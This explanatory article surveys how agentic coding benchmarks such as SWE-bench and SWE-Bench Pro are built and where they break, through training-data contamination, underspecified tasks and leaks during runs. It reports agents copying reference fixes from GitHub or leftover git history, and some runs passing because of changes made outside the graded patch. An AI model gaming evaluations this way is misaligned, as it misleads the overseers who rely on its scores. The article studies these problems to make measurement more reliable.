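# Contamination and underspecification in agentic coding benchmarks

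## How is an agentic coding benchmark built, and what should its score mean?

An agentic coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measures how well an AI system can do software work without help. For each task, the system receives a repository (the complete source code of a software project) and a written description of a change to make. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code. When it stops, a separate program runs tests the system never saw and records whether the change works. The usual score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks the system solves with one attempt at each.

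The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, such as a file viewer and a command line, and feeds the results back to it.

Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) observes that AI companies print these scores in launch announcements and that other companies use them to choose which tools to buy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company also treats such a score as one sign of how much a model could do autonomously, under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities.

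Two faults can make a benchmark's score unreliable. A benchmark is contaminated when a model was trained on its tasks, their solutions or closely related material. A task is underspecified when its tests require something that a competent reader could not infer from the description and the repository. Both faults arise from how people build the tasks, and the best example to study is SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark that many later ones extend or revise.

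### From pull request to task

Before SWE-bench, coding benchmarks mostly consisted of short exercises. HumanEval, the standard one, has 164, most of which can be solved in a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) instead took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers host and discuss code. A GitHub user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a bundle of code changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests also add tests for the new behaviour. A benchmark can therefore use the issue as the task, the developer's code as the reference solution and the tests to grade new solutions.

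The builders started with the hundred most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and ended with 12 repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra library SymPy. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have more tests. But Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this popularity also makes it very likely that language models have trained on the same code.

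Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories. They kept a pull request if maintainers had merged it, it referred to an issue it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24") and it changed at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

Next, the team restored the code to its state before each fix. Every pull request records its base commit, the version of the project the developer started from, which still contains the bug. The team made its own copies of the repositories so that later changes to the originals could not destroy the old versions.

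The titles and descriptions of the linked issues became the specification, which is all the agent is told about what to do. Jimenez and colleagues included comments on an issue only if they were posted before the pull request's first commit, because later comments might discuss the fix. The text averages 195 words, and nobody rewrote it for readers from outside the project.

A script then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task.

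To sort the tests, the team first set up an environment by hand for each release of each project, with the right version of Python and supporting libraries. They installed the old code, added the new tests and ran the test files, then applied the reference patch and ran the same files again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check the fix itself. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that the fix has not broken anything else. The team discarded any candidate that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install or run.

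Suppose a developer fixes a bug by adding a new function, and the test calls that function directly. The issue will rarely mention a name that the developer picked later, so even a skilled programmer who fixes the bug would fail the test. Jimenez and colleagues therefore also removed tasks whose first test run produced the errors typical of missing names. They knew about underspecification from the start and screened automatically for one form of it, but OpenAI later found a task of this kind that the filter had missed.

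After all this, 2,294 tasks remained, about one for every forty pull requests. Django supplies 850 of them. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch changes 33 of them. At least half of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, while the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51.

Grading repeats the sorting procedure with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. In the first experiments, each model received the issue and some retrieved files and had to write a patch straight away, rather than working as an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

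### The kernS bug

SymPy provides a small example of a task that works. The library often simplifies a formula while reading it, which can leave the formula with a very different structure from the one the user typed. SymPy's documentation offers a function called kernS as a stopgap. A user found that kernS crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) and opened a short issue containing a few lines of Python that reproduce the crash, along with the resulting error, which occurs because the function reads a variable named "kern" before it has a value.

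The agent receives the issue and the SymPy code from before the fix. It can run the user's code to reproduce the crash, then find the faulty line. It could fix the bug in several ways, such as giving the variable a value on every path through the function or skipping the faulty line when the variable has no value.

The hidden fail-to-pass test calls kernS on the same input and checks that the result equals 2\*x/(x-1). On the old code the call crashes, so the test fails. After any correct repair, the call returns the formula and the test passes, because the test checks only the function's output. The pass-to-pass tests check that behaviour that worked before still works.

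OpenAI published this task as a good example from its 2024 review of SWE-bench, in which software developers judged whether each issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They rated each question from 0 (no problem) to 3, and the kernS task received a 0 on both.

### What makes a grade right

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) states the standard that the kernS example illustrates. In a valid task, every patch that satisfies the specification passes the tests, and every other patch fails them. Let S be the set of patches that satisfy the specification and T the set that pass the tests. The task is valid if S = T.

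The standard can fail in two ways. If some patch belongs to S but not to T, the tests reject correct work. This happens when an overly strict test enforces a detail that the specification leaves open, or when the task is underspecified and omits a requirement that the tests check, which may be a whole piece of behaviour. If some patch belongs to T but not to S, the tests are too weak and accept wrong or incomplete work.

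SWE-bench's construction pipeline runs the tests before and after the fix, which shows that the untouched code fails and the reference patch passes. This is much weaker than S = T, because it checks only two patches out of an unlimited number. For all the others, the match between specification and tests depends on luck or human judgement. Even the kernS task falls a little short of S = T. A patch that returned the right answer for the one input in the issue but still crashed on similar inputs would pass the fail-to-pass test. The reviewers had no reason to mark the task down for that, because they were looking mainly for tests that reject good work.

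The word "satisfies" is also somewhat imprecise. A programmer reads an issue together with the surrounding code, and the project's conventions settle many points the issue leaves out. An omission therefore makes a task underspecified only if the repository doesn't settle the point either.

### From score to ability

People want a score so they can infer what an agent can do on work it has not seen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this inference into two steps. Outcome validity holds when an agent receives a positive grade if and only if it succeeds at the task. Task validity holds when an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability. The condition S = T ensures only outcome validity.

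Contamination undermines task validity. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Even if a contaminated agent's patch is correct and graded correctly, we can't conclude that the agent could have found the fix by reading the code, or that it would find the next fix. Mined tasks are inherently exposed to contamination because their solutions were public before the benchmark existed.

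Underspecification breaks outcome validity because an agent can do what the issue says, in a way that any maintainer might accept, and still be marked as failing. By itself, this lowers scores below the agent's real ability.

Together, contamination and underspecification can rank a weaker agent above a stronger one. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 80 are sound and 20 contain requirements that nobody could infer. An agent that has never seen any of the tasks but can solve every sound one scores 80%. A weaker agent that solves 65 of the sound tasks itself and has memorised the reference patches for the 20 faulty ones scores 85%. In 2026, OpenAI reported evidence that real models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to succeed because they had information that the specification lacked.

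Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on how the reader uses it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. An inflated score would hurt this director. For someone using the same score to decide whether a model is dangerously autonomous, a score that is too low is at least as worrying as one that is too high.

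Even without contamination or underspecification, the score would support only a modest claim. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed OpenAI's review, and Brand and Denain found that around 90% of them are fixes an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. They concluded that a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. Such a score would not show whether models can design a new system.

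The score also describes the whole agent, which includes the model and its scaffold. Brand and Denain cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which resolved 23% of the Verified tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. This effect has since shrunk for some models. When Dan and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds each in 2026, the choice of scaffold changed the resolve rate by less than two percentage points for two models and by 7.5 points for the third.

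### Mined tasks and written tasks

Researchers call tasks like SWE-bench's "mined" because they come from work that people had already done for other reasons. Mining takes little effort and gives real problems in real code. The drawback, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is that the issues and tests were not written for someone who sees only the issue and might solve it differently. People wrote the issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and a developer who adds a test usually wants to confirm one particular change.

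The alternative is to write tasks specifically for the benchmark. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line, is the best-known example. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-crafted tasks that people have checked. Each task has an instruction, a container (a packaged computing environment that runs the same way everywhere), a set of tests and a reference solution. The tasks range from compiling code to training models and configuring systems. The same person can write the instruction and tests together, and correct any mismatch before an agent attempts the task.

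That control takes labour, which is one reason Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks while SWE-bench has 2,294. It can also make tasks less realistic. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that tasks in this field often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not carry over to routine work. A carefully written task can also still end up in training data, because once someone posts it publicly with its solution, it is as exposed as any GitHub issue.

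Many benchmarks combine these methods. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses code changes mined from project histories, but people rewrote the problem statements and added a list of requirements. The specification names any new function or class that the tests call by name. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws its tasks from repositories and grades solutions by criteria that open-source maintainers wrote. A solution that misses a blocking criterion scores zero.

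*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) moves further from mining. The agent builds 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and a second agent then operates each finished product in a browser, following a total of 544 test plans. Because this grader uses the product as a customer would, function names in the code should not determine the result.

### The benchmarks and OpenAI's recommendations, 2023 to 2026

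Ganhotra describes a pattern in this history, where developers adopt a fixed benchmark, scores rise towards the ceiling, and a newer benchmark replaces it. These are the main dates.

- October 2023: Jimenez and colleagues publish SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks.
- 13 August 2024: OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench team, releases SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks are meant to replace the original set.
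- September 2025: The data company Scale AI publishes SWE-Bench Pro, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. It releases 731 of them and keeps the rest private.
- 23 February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores on Verified, urges other developers to stop as well, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks exist. The best Verified score by then is 80.9%.
- 8 July 2026: OpenAI withdraws its recommendation of Pro, a date that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* confirms. On the public tasks, the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI names no successor and asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.
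- October 2026: Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI release SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the public part with 642 tasks. The best agent that Dan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, resolves 99.4% of them.

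## How can a solution reach the agent before or during the test?

The solutions to mined tasks are public, so they can reach an agent through the model's training data, the task's specification, or the environment in which the test runs. Model developers choose the training data, the benchmark's builders select or write the specification, and whoever runs the test decides what the agent can access.

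### In training

The most basic exposure is through the repository itself. Once maintainers merge a fix, every later copy of the project contains it, so a model that trains on the current version of Django reads the repaired functions as ordinary code. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) calculated in *SWE-Bench+* that 94% of SWE-bench's tasks were older than the training data cutoffs of the models they examined, and those models are now old. Only the model developer can prevent this exposure, by leaving the repositories out of the training data, but that would exclude some of the most widely used Python code.

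Pull requests and the discussions around them expose more, because a pull request shows the changed lines on their own, usually with the tests and a link to the issue. A developer could filter out the pull requests behind known benchmark tasks. But as OpenAI points out, people use and discuss these projects widely, so the same information turns up in many other places.

A project's release notes list what changed in each version. They contain little code but reveal names and behaviour. For example, the tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted the task, its reasoning included the correct suggestion that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had been exposed to the release notes.

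A copy of the benchmark dataset reveals the most, because it holds the specification, the reference patch and the hidden tests together. To make this exposure less likely, OpenAI advises benchmark builders to protect the files with a password and include canary strings, marker texts that let model developers recognise a benchmark and filter it out. But builders can't control what other people repost. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that one agent came across a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, including hidden tests and the reference patch. A program that collects training data could find the same page.

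Published agent runs can also expose solutions. Researchers often release the full record of a run, including the model's steps and final patch, so that others can check the result. Aleithan and colleagues took the patches they studied from a public SWE-bench collection. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reused patches by five models from a collection run by the research institute Epoch AI. Dan and colleagues released 5,778 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Every successful run contains a working solution, so a model that trains on these records can learn the answers. Researchers could keep their runs private, but then outsiders could no longer check them for copied answers.

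Developers also train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to patches that pass the tests. The training tasks often have the same format as the benchmark's, a container with a repository and tests. If they come from the same repositories, the model gets practice on that code, and if they include a benchmark task, training rewards the model for solving it. Whoever assembles the training tasks can prevent this by excluding the benchmark's repositories.

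Practicing on the test tasks can raise an agent's score even when the model does not change. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) let an automatic method rewrite a scaffold using feedback from 350 tasks, then scored the scaffold on the same tasks. The resolve rate rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points with each of three models. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but they warn that the comparison with other scaffolds is not fair.

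### Knowing a repository and remembering a fix

A maintainer who has worked on Django for years knows where its database code is, how its tests are organised and what conventions a new parameter should follow. A model trained on Django's code has much of the same knowledge and can use it on other Django issues, whereas remembering one task's fix helps with little beyond that task.

The base commit is a reasonable dividing line between general knowledge and a leak, because a maintainer fixing the issue could know everything about the project up to that day and nothing that came later. By this standard, the edit_only parameter is a leak, even though it looks like general knowledge of Django, because nobody had yet added it to the task's version of the code.

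Even legitimate familiarity with a codebase limits what a score means. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI question whether results on SWE-bench Verified carry over to private code that the models were not trained on.

### In the specification

An issue sometimes contains its own solution. A user who reports a bug may already have found the faulty line and pasted in a correction. SWE-bench uses issues unedited, so the correction appears in the task description. Researchers call this solution leakage, and only the benchmark's builders can prevent it.

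Two reviews from 2024 measured how often the issue text gave away the solution, using tools that are now outdated. Aleithan and colleagues studied SWE-agent with GPT-4, then the leading open-source entry on SWE-bench. Its published results listed 286 tasks as resolved, of which 251 had passed every test according to the logs. Three of the researchers independently compared each of these 251 patches with the reference patch and read the issue and its discussion, then settled their disagreements together. For 82 patches, or 32.67%, the issue or its comments spelled out the solution. In one SymPy issue, the reporter had supplied the exact code change. The researchers attributed a further 31% of the patches to weak tests.

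The share was almost the same on two subsets of the benchmark, with 18 of 54 passing patches on the 300-task SWE-bench Lite and 37 of 112 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's review of the Verified tasks had not screened for leaked solutions.

The 32.67% is a share of the agent's successes, not of all tasks, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the hint. The figure also includes cases where the solution appeared only in comments on the issue. Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models receive the comments, but Brand and Denain say that a standard run supplies only the issue's title and body. An agent in such a run would have had fewer answers to copy.

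*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead classified the issue texts of all 300 Lite tasks by hand. It found the exact reference patch in 4.3% of them and a complete description of the necessary steps in another 9.7%. The total, 14%, is less than half the share that Aleithan and colleagues found among successes. A lower share is expected across all tasks, because the tools compared in *Agentless* did better when the issue explained the solution, which makes such tasks more common among successes.

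A hint can also mislead the agent. In 5.0% of the Lite tasks, the issue proposed a different solution from the one the developers adopted. Xia and colleagues built a cleaned set of 249 tasks by removing those with an exact patch, a misleading solution or too little information. Most tools scored within three points of their original scores on this set, some higher and some lower, because the cleaning removed both unfairly easy and unfairly hard tasks.

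Specifications written for a benchmark can also give away the solution. Dan and colleagues found solution leakage to be the main defect in 22 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. They repaired 18 and discarded 4. The specification writers had either described the reference patch one file at a time or included values that the tests look for. One instruction specified which error-handling block to update in which function. The repaired version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. However, it is hard to distinguish helpful detail from leakage. Engineers left 45 tasks unchanged because they rejected the auditors' objections, 26 of which were about leakage.

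### During the run

Most software projects use Git, which stores the project's history alongside its code as a series of saved changes, or commits. If the builders leave commits from after the base commit in the container, the agent can read the reference patch there with ordinary commands. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, distinguish this from contamination, because the model need not have memorised anything.

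Both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro originally had this flaw. In SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Zheng and colleagues traced the flaw to preparation code that cleaned the history of Python repositories but not of others. Jain reports that the SWE-bench team has since removed the later history from its containers.

An agent with open network access can find the same information in the merged pull request on GitHub. Details of the container may prompt it to look. Jain describes a task about a bug in jq, a command-line tool, where the container had a newer version of jq without the bug. The agent failed to reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

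While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114. Some of these failures may be bad luck, because agents don't solve the same tasks on every run. But luck should produce changes in both directions, and in another team's repair of the benchmark, which Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

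Jain's comparison covers more models. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It judged that the model had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in leftover history in 9%. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Jain repeated the test with the history removed and the network restricted, the resolve rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has an interest in the outcome because it sells a competing model, Composer, but Composer 2.5's resolve rate fell even more. The result does support Jain's preference for benchmarks built on private code, and Cursor has such a benchmark.

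These figures suggest that models often copy fixes they could have found themselves. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet blocking the sources lowered its score by only 14.1 points. So the model could not replace roughly a quarter of the retrieved solutions with its own work. For the model that Dan and colleagues tested, the share was about a third.

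Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services measured the effect of leftover history alone. They kept the network closed and ran each model five times on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with and without the later commits. The table shows some of their results (rows marked "history") beside Jain's (rows marked "history and network").

| Benchmark | Closed off | Model | Open | Sealed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
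| SWE-Bench Pro | History and network | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | History and network | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | History and network | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | History and network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | History | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
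| SWE-Bench Pro | History | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | History | GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | History | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks. After they removed the leftover history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0, and none of the eight models scored higher. Each model ran only once per condition, so the smaller differences could be chance.

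How much a model gains from later commits depends on its habits and instructions. Most models Gupta and colleagues tested rarely looked at later commits and lost almost nothing without them. But when they told Qwen3.6 27B to consult a file's history before editing it, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% in the cleaned containers. Checking the history is ordinary good practice, so a company could easily put such an instruction in its scaffold without intending to cheat.

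The two sets of results also differ for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain measured a drop of less than one point with both sources closed, while Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of 6.87 points with only the history closed. They used different scaffolds and prompts, and Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt. No fixed correction can therefore convert a model's open score into a sealed one.

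Retrieval can also exaggerate progress. Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open Multilingual runs but by only 6.0 in the sealed runs. Newer models do not always retrieve so heavily, however. When Dan and colleagues ran the later Claude Opus 5 on the repaired V2 tasks with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the task's own repository.

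### Defences against retrieval

Benchmark builders can remove the later history once for all users. Gupta and colleagues delete what came after the base commit and keep the earlier history, which a maintainer would also have had. Jain removes the earlier history too, giving the agent a repository with a single commit, and restores the original history only for grading.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a study of security fixes, also uses a single commit, and explains why earlier history can matter. Some bugs are old faults that have come back, so an earlier commit may already show the fix. In one run with the full history available, the agent found such a commit, followed its change almost line for line and described it as the pattern used before. A maintainer might well do the same, so limiting the history to one commit prevents the leak but also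 rules out a legitimate way of working.

Evaluators can also forbid retrieval and check for it afterwards. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bars agents from retrieving material from the web or inspecting project history. Where the evaluators cannot disable history commands in an agent's settings, they search the record of each run and count a success as a failure if a forbidden command appears. This check also rejects successes by agents that looked only at earlier commits, and it misses any command that is not on the forbidden list.

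Whoever runs the test can limit the agent's network access, either by blocking known sites or by blocking everything except approved ones. Allowing only approved sites is safer, because nobody can list every page that might hold a copy of the answer. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the server that runs the model, and they also disable search tools that operate outside the container. Jain also permits a list of sites that supply software packages. These limits can block web pages or images that some issues link to and that a programmer would want to see. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* accepts this loss because it considers leakage the greater risk. Some benchmarks can't be cut off from the network. Gupta and colleagues left it open for Terminal-Bench 2.0 because the tasks require it.

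Dan and colleagues found that a closed network was not enough. SWE-Bench Pro's original software ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. The team now saves the agent's code changes as a patch and tests it in a fresh copy of the container. A few runs that had passed only because of changes outside the patch now fail. Testing in a fresh container does not reveal deception within the patch itself, so the team also inspects the patches and run records.

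These measures stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but not from recalling one it memorised in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. Even a score from a sealed test, such as Opus 4.8's 73.0%, may partly reflect fixes that the model remembers.

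## How can one tell whether a model remembers a task?

A developer could search its own training data for a task's fix, but few let outsiders do this, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's output whether it remembers the task. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking the model's patch against the reference patch is unreliable. A model can work out the same patch from the issue, and a model that remembers the fix can write it differently, especially after a long run of edits and tests.

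Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for text it was trained on. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Four such methods did little better than guessing when Wu and colleagues tried them on open models with known training data.

Most other tests withhold information the model would need to work out the answer. Some answers are easy to guess, so success suggests memory only if the model does worse on similar tasks it is less likely to have seen.

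### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed fixing. The models saw no code and no list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the models scored between 60% and 76%.

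A model can get some of these answers right without remembering the task. An issue may mention the file, and anyone who has worked on Django can guess where its login code is. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside Verified, 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 repositories, and 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. They also calculated accuracy excluding issues that mention a file path or import statement. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models.

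| Tasks | o3, all issues | o3, no path in issue | Claude 4 Opus, all issues | Claude 4 Opus, no path in issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the other projects, but its chart shows 55% and 56% for these two models.

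Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember individual tasks and also know the 12 SWE-bench repositories unusually well. The table gives little support to the second conclusion. Knowledge of those repositories should also help with their newer issues, yet the models did only slightly better on these than on issues from other projects.

The evidence that models remember individual tasks is better but not conclusive. The small drop from Verified to other SWE-bench tasks may only reflect OpenAI's choice of Verified tasks partly for their clear issues. The larger drop on newer issues is what one would expect if the models remembered older fixes. But developers may have added or moved some of the relevant files after the models were trained, which would also make the newer issues harder.

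*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs, after discarding vague issues by hand. It also used 159 issues from the January and September 2025 releases of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. Both releases are later than November 2024, the training cutoff the paper gives for the models.

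Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed every file in the reference patch for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 12% of the BeetleBox tasks. On SWE-rebench, it did so for 17% of the January tasks and 12% of the September tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar results.

This gap exaggerates the role of memory, because listing every file is harder when a fix changes several files, and Prathifkumar and colleagues did not match the benchmarks on the number of files changed. If naming one correct file counts as success, the score rises from 65% to 73% on Verified but from 12% to 43% on BeetleBox, so the gap shrinks from fivefold to less than twofold. The model also named at least one correct file for about 35% of the SWE-rebench issues, which suggests how often general knowledge and guessing can succeed on new tasks.

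The researchers then gave the models a list of the repository's files. With the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 84% of the Verified tasks and 87% of the January issues, but it still did worse on the September issues (74%) and BeetleBox (69%). This suggests that, at least on the January issues, it had done worse before because it didn't know the file paths. A maintainer would know the paths too, so naming a file is weak evidence that a model remembers the fix.

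### Reproducing the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce code. They removed the functions that the reference patch changes and gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. The model then had to write those functions. Because most functions can be written in many ways, a close match suggests that the model remembers the code.

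To measure the match, they split the code into tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words, and compared every run of five consecutive tokens:

overlap = 100 × (five-token runs in the model's code that also occur in the reference code) / (all five-token runs in the model's code)

If the model repeats a run, each copy counts only up to the number of times the run occurs in the reference.

Suppose the reference code is `if username is None or password is None: return`. Counting each word and the colon as one token, it has ten tokens and so six runs of five tokens. If the model writes "email" instead of "password", five of its six runs contain the wrong word, and the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%. If it writes `if None in (username, password): return`, which does the same thing, the overlap is zero. High overlap therefore suggests copying, but low overlap doesn't rule out memorization,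 because the model may have reworded what it remembered.

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 35% on Verified and 29% on other SWE-bench tasks. Its overlap fell to 18% on newer issues from the same repositories and 14% on other popular projects. Claude 4 Sonnet came second on Verified with 28%, and the other six models ranged from 3.6% to 18.5%. All eight models overlapped more on Verified than on the newer issues.

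Most fixes change only a few lines of a function, so a model could get a high overlap by remembering the old, faulty version. That would be legitimate knowledge of the project, since the agent receives the old code anyway. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the models' code with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' overlap with the fixed version was roughly three to six points higher than with the faulty one, so most of the 35% came from code that was there before the fix.

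The small difference still suggests that the models had learned some of the fixes. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the faulty version, even though they had again been given an issue that called for a fix. The Claude models also wrote code closer to the fixed version on the other popular projects. They had probably learned fixed code from many repositories, whether or not it was part of a benchmark.

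In another test, the models were not shown the issue. They saw only the code just before each place that the reference patch changes, and had to continue it. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so it is unclear how often a model would succeed by guessing. Many fixes change a single line, and the preceding code sometimes makes that line predictable.

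### Prompting for recall

To test whether models remembered the Verified tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It could ask questions for up to 15 turns per task, and it changed its approach in response to the answers. It could also write the opening words of a model's reply.

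After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the solution and might have revealed it, so a second judge checked every strong case for leaked information. People also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, one for each model, though these are not equally convincing.

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It reproduced details of the issue and the exact change to the code, including the line numbers. This is the strongest example, because the prompt contained nothing from which to work out the answer.
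- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of an issue title, which said that a Django login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and gave the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint had not mentioned passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check before the code that looks for the username under another name, while the reference patch puts it after.
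- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But these are the lines that the fix deleted. They were in the repository before the fix, so quoting them shows detailed knowledge of the old code and not of the solution.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong recall, so these examples can't be used to calculate a contamination rate. When OpenAI used the same method on SWE-Bench Pro, it found far fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch. The method therefore doesn't find strong recall on every benchmark, although a test on tasks newer than the models would have been a better control.

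Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, do report rates. Human experts divided each Verified issue into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The model began with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and the experts revealed more in each round. They compared every answer with the hidden solution and looked for details that the prompt had not supplied. They then assigned one of four grades:

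- no valid recall
- recall of the affected files or of names in the code
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of the patch itself or of details from the tests

Chen and colleagues found what they call clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and more than 18% reached the highest grade. The 65% appears to include tasks where the model recalled only files or names. Much of it may be good guessing, since the models Liang and colleagues tested could name the right file for about half of the newer issues.

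The 18% is harder to explain this way, although a model can sometimes work out a one-line fix from a clear description. Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks newer than one of their models in an experiment on rewritten repositories, but did not report recall rates for them. Without that comparison, the 18% is an upper estimate of how often the models remembered a patch or test.

### Looking for memory in finished solutions

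A model that recites a fix when asked may not use that fix when solving the task. Other tests therefore examine the solutions models produce in ordinary attempts.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, assumes that a remembered fix comes out the same each time, while reasoning leads to different solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine Verified tasks in five separate sessions each, seeing only the issue. Song used the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible, but small differences in how the hardware runs the model still cause some variation. Each task then received a contamination score:

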